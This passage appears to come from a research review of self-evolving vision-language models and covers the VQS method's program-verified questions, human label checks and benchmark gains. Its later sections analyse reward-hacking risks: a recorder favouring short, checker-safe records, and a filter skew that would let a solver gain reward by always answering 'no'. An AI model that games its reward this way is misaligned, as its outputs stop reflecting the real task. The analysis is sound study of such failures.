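The protection is weaker while only the votes are being trained. The clues then come from a fixed style of play, and voters can learn to recognise a spy by vague wording or repetition of earlier clues, which would still count as a correct vote. These risks follow from the rules of the game and are not reported failures. Giving some players the wrong image at the voting stage would test for them. Voters who compare the clues with their picture should then become much less accurate.

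### From facts to an answer

*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, September 2026) presents VQS, short for "verifiable QA generation for self-evolving models", which uses programs rather than voters or players to determine the answers. The model first converts each image into a structured record. A chart becomes a table of values, a diagram becomes a list of labels and arrows, and a photograph becomes a list of objects with their attributes and relations. Programs from 70 hand-written families then read the record, write a question and compute its answer.

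One example from the paper starts with an infographic that gives figures for several countries:

1. The model records 1,334 for China and 340 for the U.S.
2. A program takes these two entries, writes "How much higher is China than U.S.?" and computes 1,334 − 340 = 994.
3. The model rewrites the question in more natural English without changing the answer.
4. A checker looks at the image again and confirms both numbers.
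5. The model tries to answer four times without the image. None of its guesses is 994, so the question stays in.

The solver then answers each question eight times, and VQS drops any question that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong. The GRPO stage gives a reward of 0.9 for matching the computed answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. The recording model, the checker and the solver all start from the same VLM.

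### Wrong facts and missing facts

A program can calculate correctly from misread values. In another example, the model read a chart of spending as a percentage of GDP and recorded 4.8 for each of 2021, 2022 and 2023. A program added these as the three highest values and got 14.4. The checker read about 5.4 or 5.5 for those years, so VQS discarded the question.

The same example shows that checking each recorded fact cannot reveal facts the record leaves out. The record stopped at 2023, but the chart continued to 2030, where the value reached 5.9. If the model had correctly recorded the three years as 5.45, 5.4 and 5.45, every fact would have passed the check, but the computed answer of 16.3 would still have been wrong because the highest values came later. Questions about totals, maxima and counts are the most vulnerable to such omissions.

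Rewriting can introduce errors too. At 8B, 99.1% of the rewritten questions still matched their programs. In every failure, the rewrite swapped two years in a yes/no comparison.

### Human checks of 500 labels

Heakl and colleagues had people check the answers to 500 questions against the images, 125 for each of the four kinds of image. They compared VQS with a majority vote over five answers and with a model judge that picked an acceptable answer from the same five.

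| Source of the answer | Questions kept | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 23.6% |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 17.8% |
| VQS | 76.0% | 5.6% |

VQS discards more questions, which could make its labels look better only because the hard questions are gone. This can't fully explain its advantage over the vote. Even if the vote also kept only 380 questions, and every question it dropped had a wrong label, about 7.6% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. The model judge could in theory match VQS this way, but only by identifying its own errors almost perfectly.

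The questions cover VQS's own template families, so the comparison tests its labels on the kinds of question that suit VQS best. It provides little evidence about free-form questions, which the vote and the judge can also label.

### Results at three sizes

Heakl and colleagues trained three Qwen3-VL models and reran earlier methods on them. Their strongest rival was VISE, which rewards a model for locating the same object after a known change to the image. These are averages over ten benchmarks:

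| Method | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.2 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| VisPlay | 59.5 | 66.5 | 69.0 |
| Vision-Zero | 60.0 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| VISE | 60.2 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| VQS | 62.4 | 69.0 | 71.2 |

VQS gained 3.2, 2.3 and 2.4 points. Two more rounds on the same images raised the 2B model's gain to 3.8 points, with no sign of the decline that RISE found. VQS also improved three models from other families by 1.5 to 1.8 points.

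VisPlay barely helped here, and at 4B it made the model slightly worse. Xu, Miao and colleagues got a better result when they ran it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with an average gain of 2.3 points across seven benchmarks. Both papers propose a rival method, but their results for VisPlay are both far below the gains that He and colleagues reported.

Two of the ten benchmarks, MMMU and ScienceQA, account for about two thirds of VQS's gain at 4B. The other eight improved by only 1.0 point on average. Models can answer many MMMU questions from text alone, so measuring how much of the gain comes from better reading of pictures would require a training run on blank images.

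Label accuracy only partly explains whether training helps. When Heakl and colleagues left the recording model untrained, 13.2% of the computed answers were wrong and the 2B solver's score fell to 58.0, below its starting point. They attribute the drop to the wrong answers. Yet VisPlay slightly improved the same model with majority-vote labels, which were wrong more often in the human check. This may be because a wrong majority label is an answer the model already tends to give, so training on it changes the model less.

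### Facts chosen because they pass

VQS also trains the model that writes the records, and this step is the most open to reward hacking. The model writes four records for each image, and each record's score is the share of its facts that the checker confirmed. The highest-scoring record becomes a training example if it contains at least four facts and its score is at least 0.10 above the average of the four.

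The score favours short, safe records. A record that lists four obvious facts, all confirmed by the checker, scores 1.00. One that lists 20 facts, 19 of them confirmed, scores 0.95, so the shorter record wins even though it leaves out most of the image. Repeated training on such choices could teach the model to record only what the checker is sure to accept.

The available evidence suggests this did not happen to a serious degree. Heakl and colleagues compared the records with human annotations, using a measure that counts missing facts as well as false ones. Training improved the records' scores by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams. But selecting records by their confirmed facts accounted for only part of the solvers' improvement. Training the 2B solver on one of the four records picked at random raised its score from 58.0 to 61.5, and using the selected record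 instead raised it to 62.4.

The checker could still miss the same errors as the recording model. It rejected 244 of 247 false facts that the researchers made by changing a number or label, but the model's own mistakes may not be like these. Among the facts it accepted from real records, at least two of four other checkers rejected 26.7% of the diagram arrows and 8.3% of the chart values. Those checkers may have been wrong in some cases, but diagrams are clearly the weakest area.

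The test for questions that don't need the image can also skew the remaining answers. It drops a question if more than half of the four blind guesses are correct. If the model, without an image, answers "yes" to 80% of yes/no questions, and half of the true answers are "yes", the test would drop 82% of the questions with the answer "yes" but only 3% of those with the answer "no". About 84% of the remaining answers would be "no", so a solver could earn most of the reward by always saying "no". This example is hypothetical, and the later difficulty filter would change the numbers. Twin scenes avoid the problem because each question appears once with each answer.

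Fixed programs prevent the drift towards unanswerable estimates, because no model chooses what kind of question to ask. They also limit the questions to what the records can hold and what people have written programs for. When Heakl and colleagues let the model write its own programs, only 85.3% of the questions matched what their programs computed, and the 2B solver's average fell by a point. The gain rose from 1.9 points with 10 hand-written families to 3.2 with all 70, and it had not yet levelled off.
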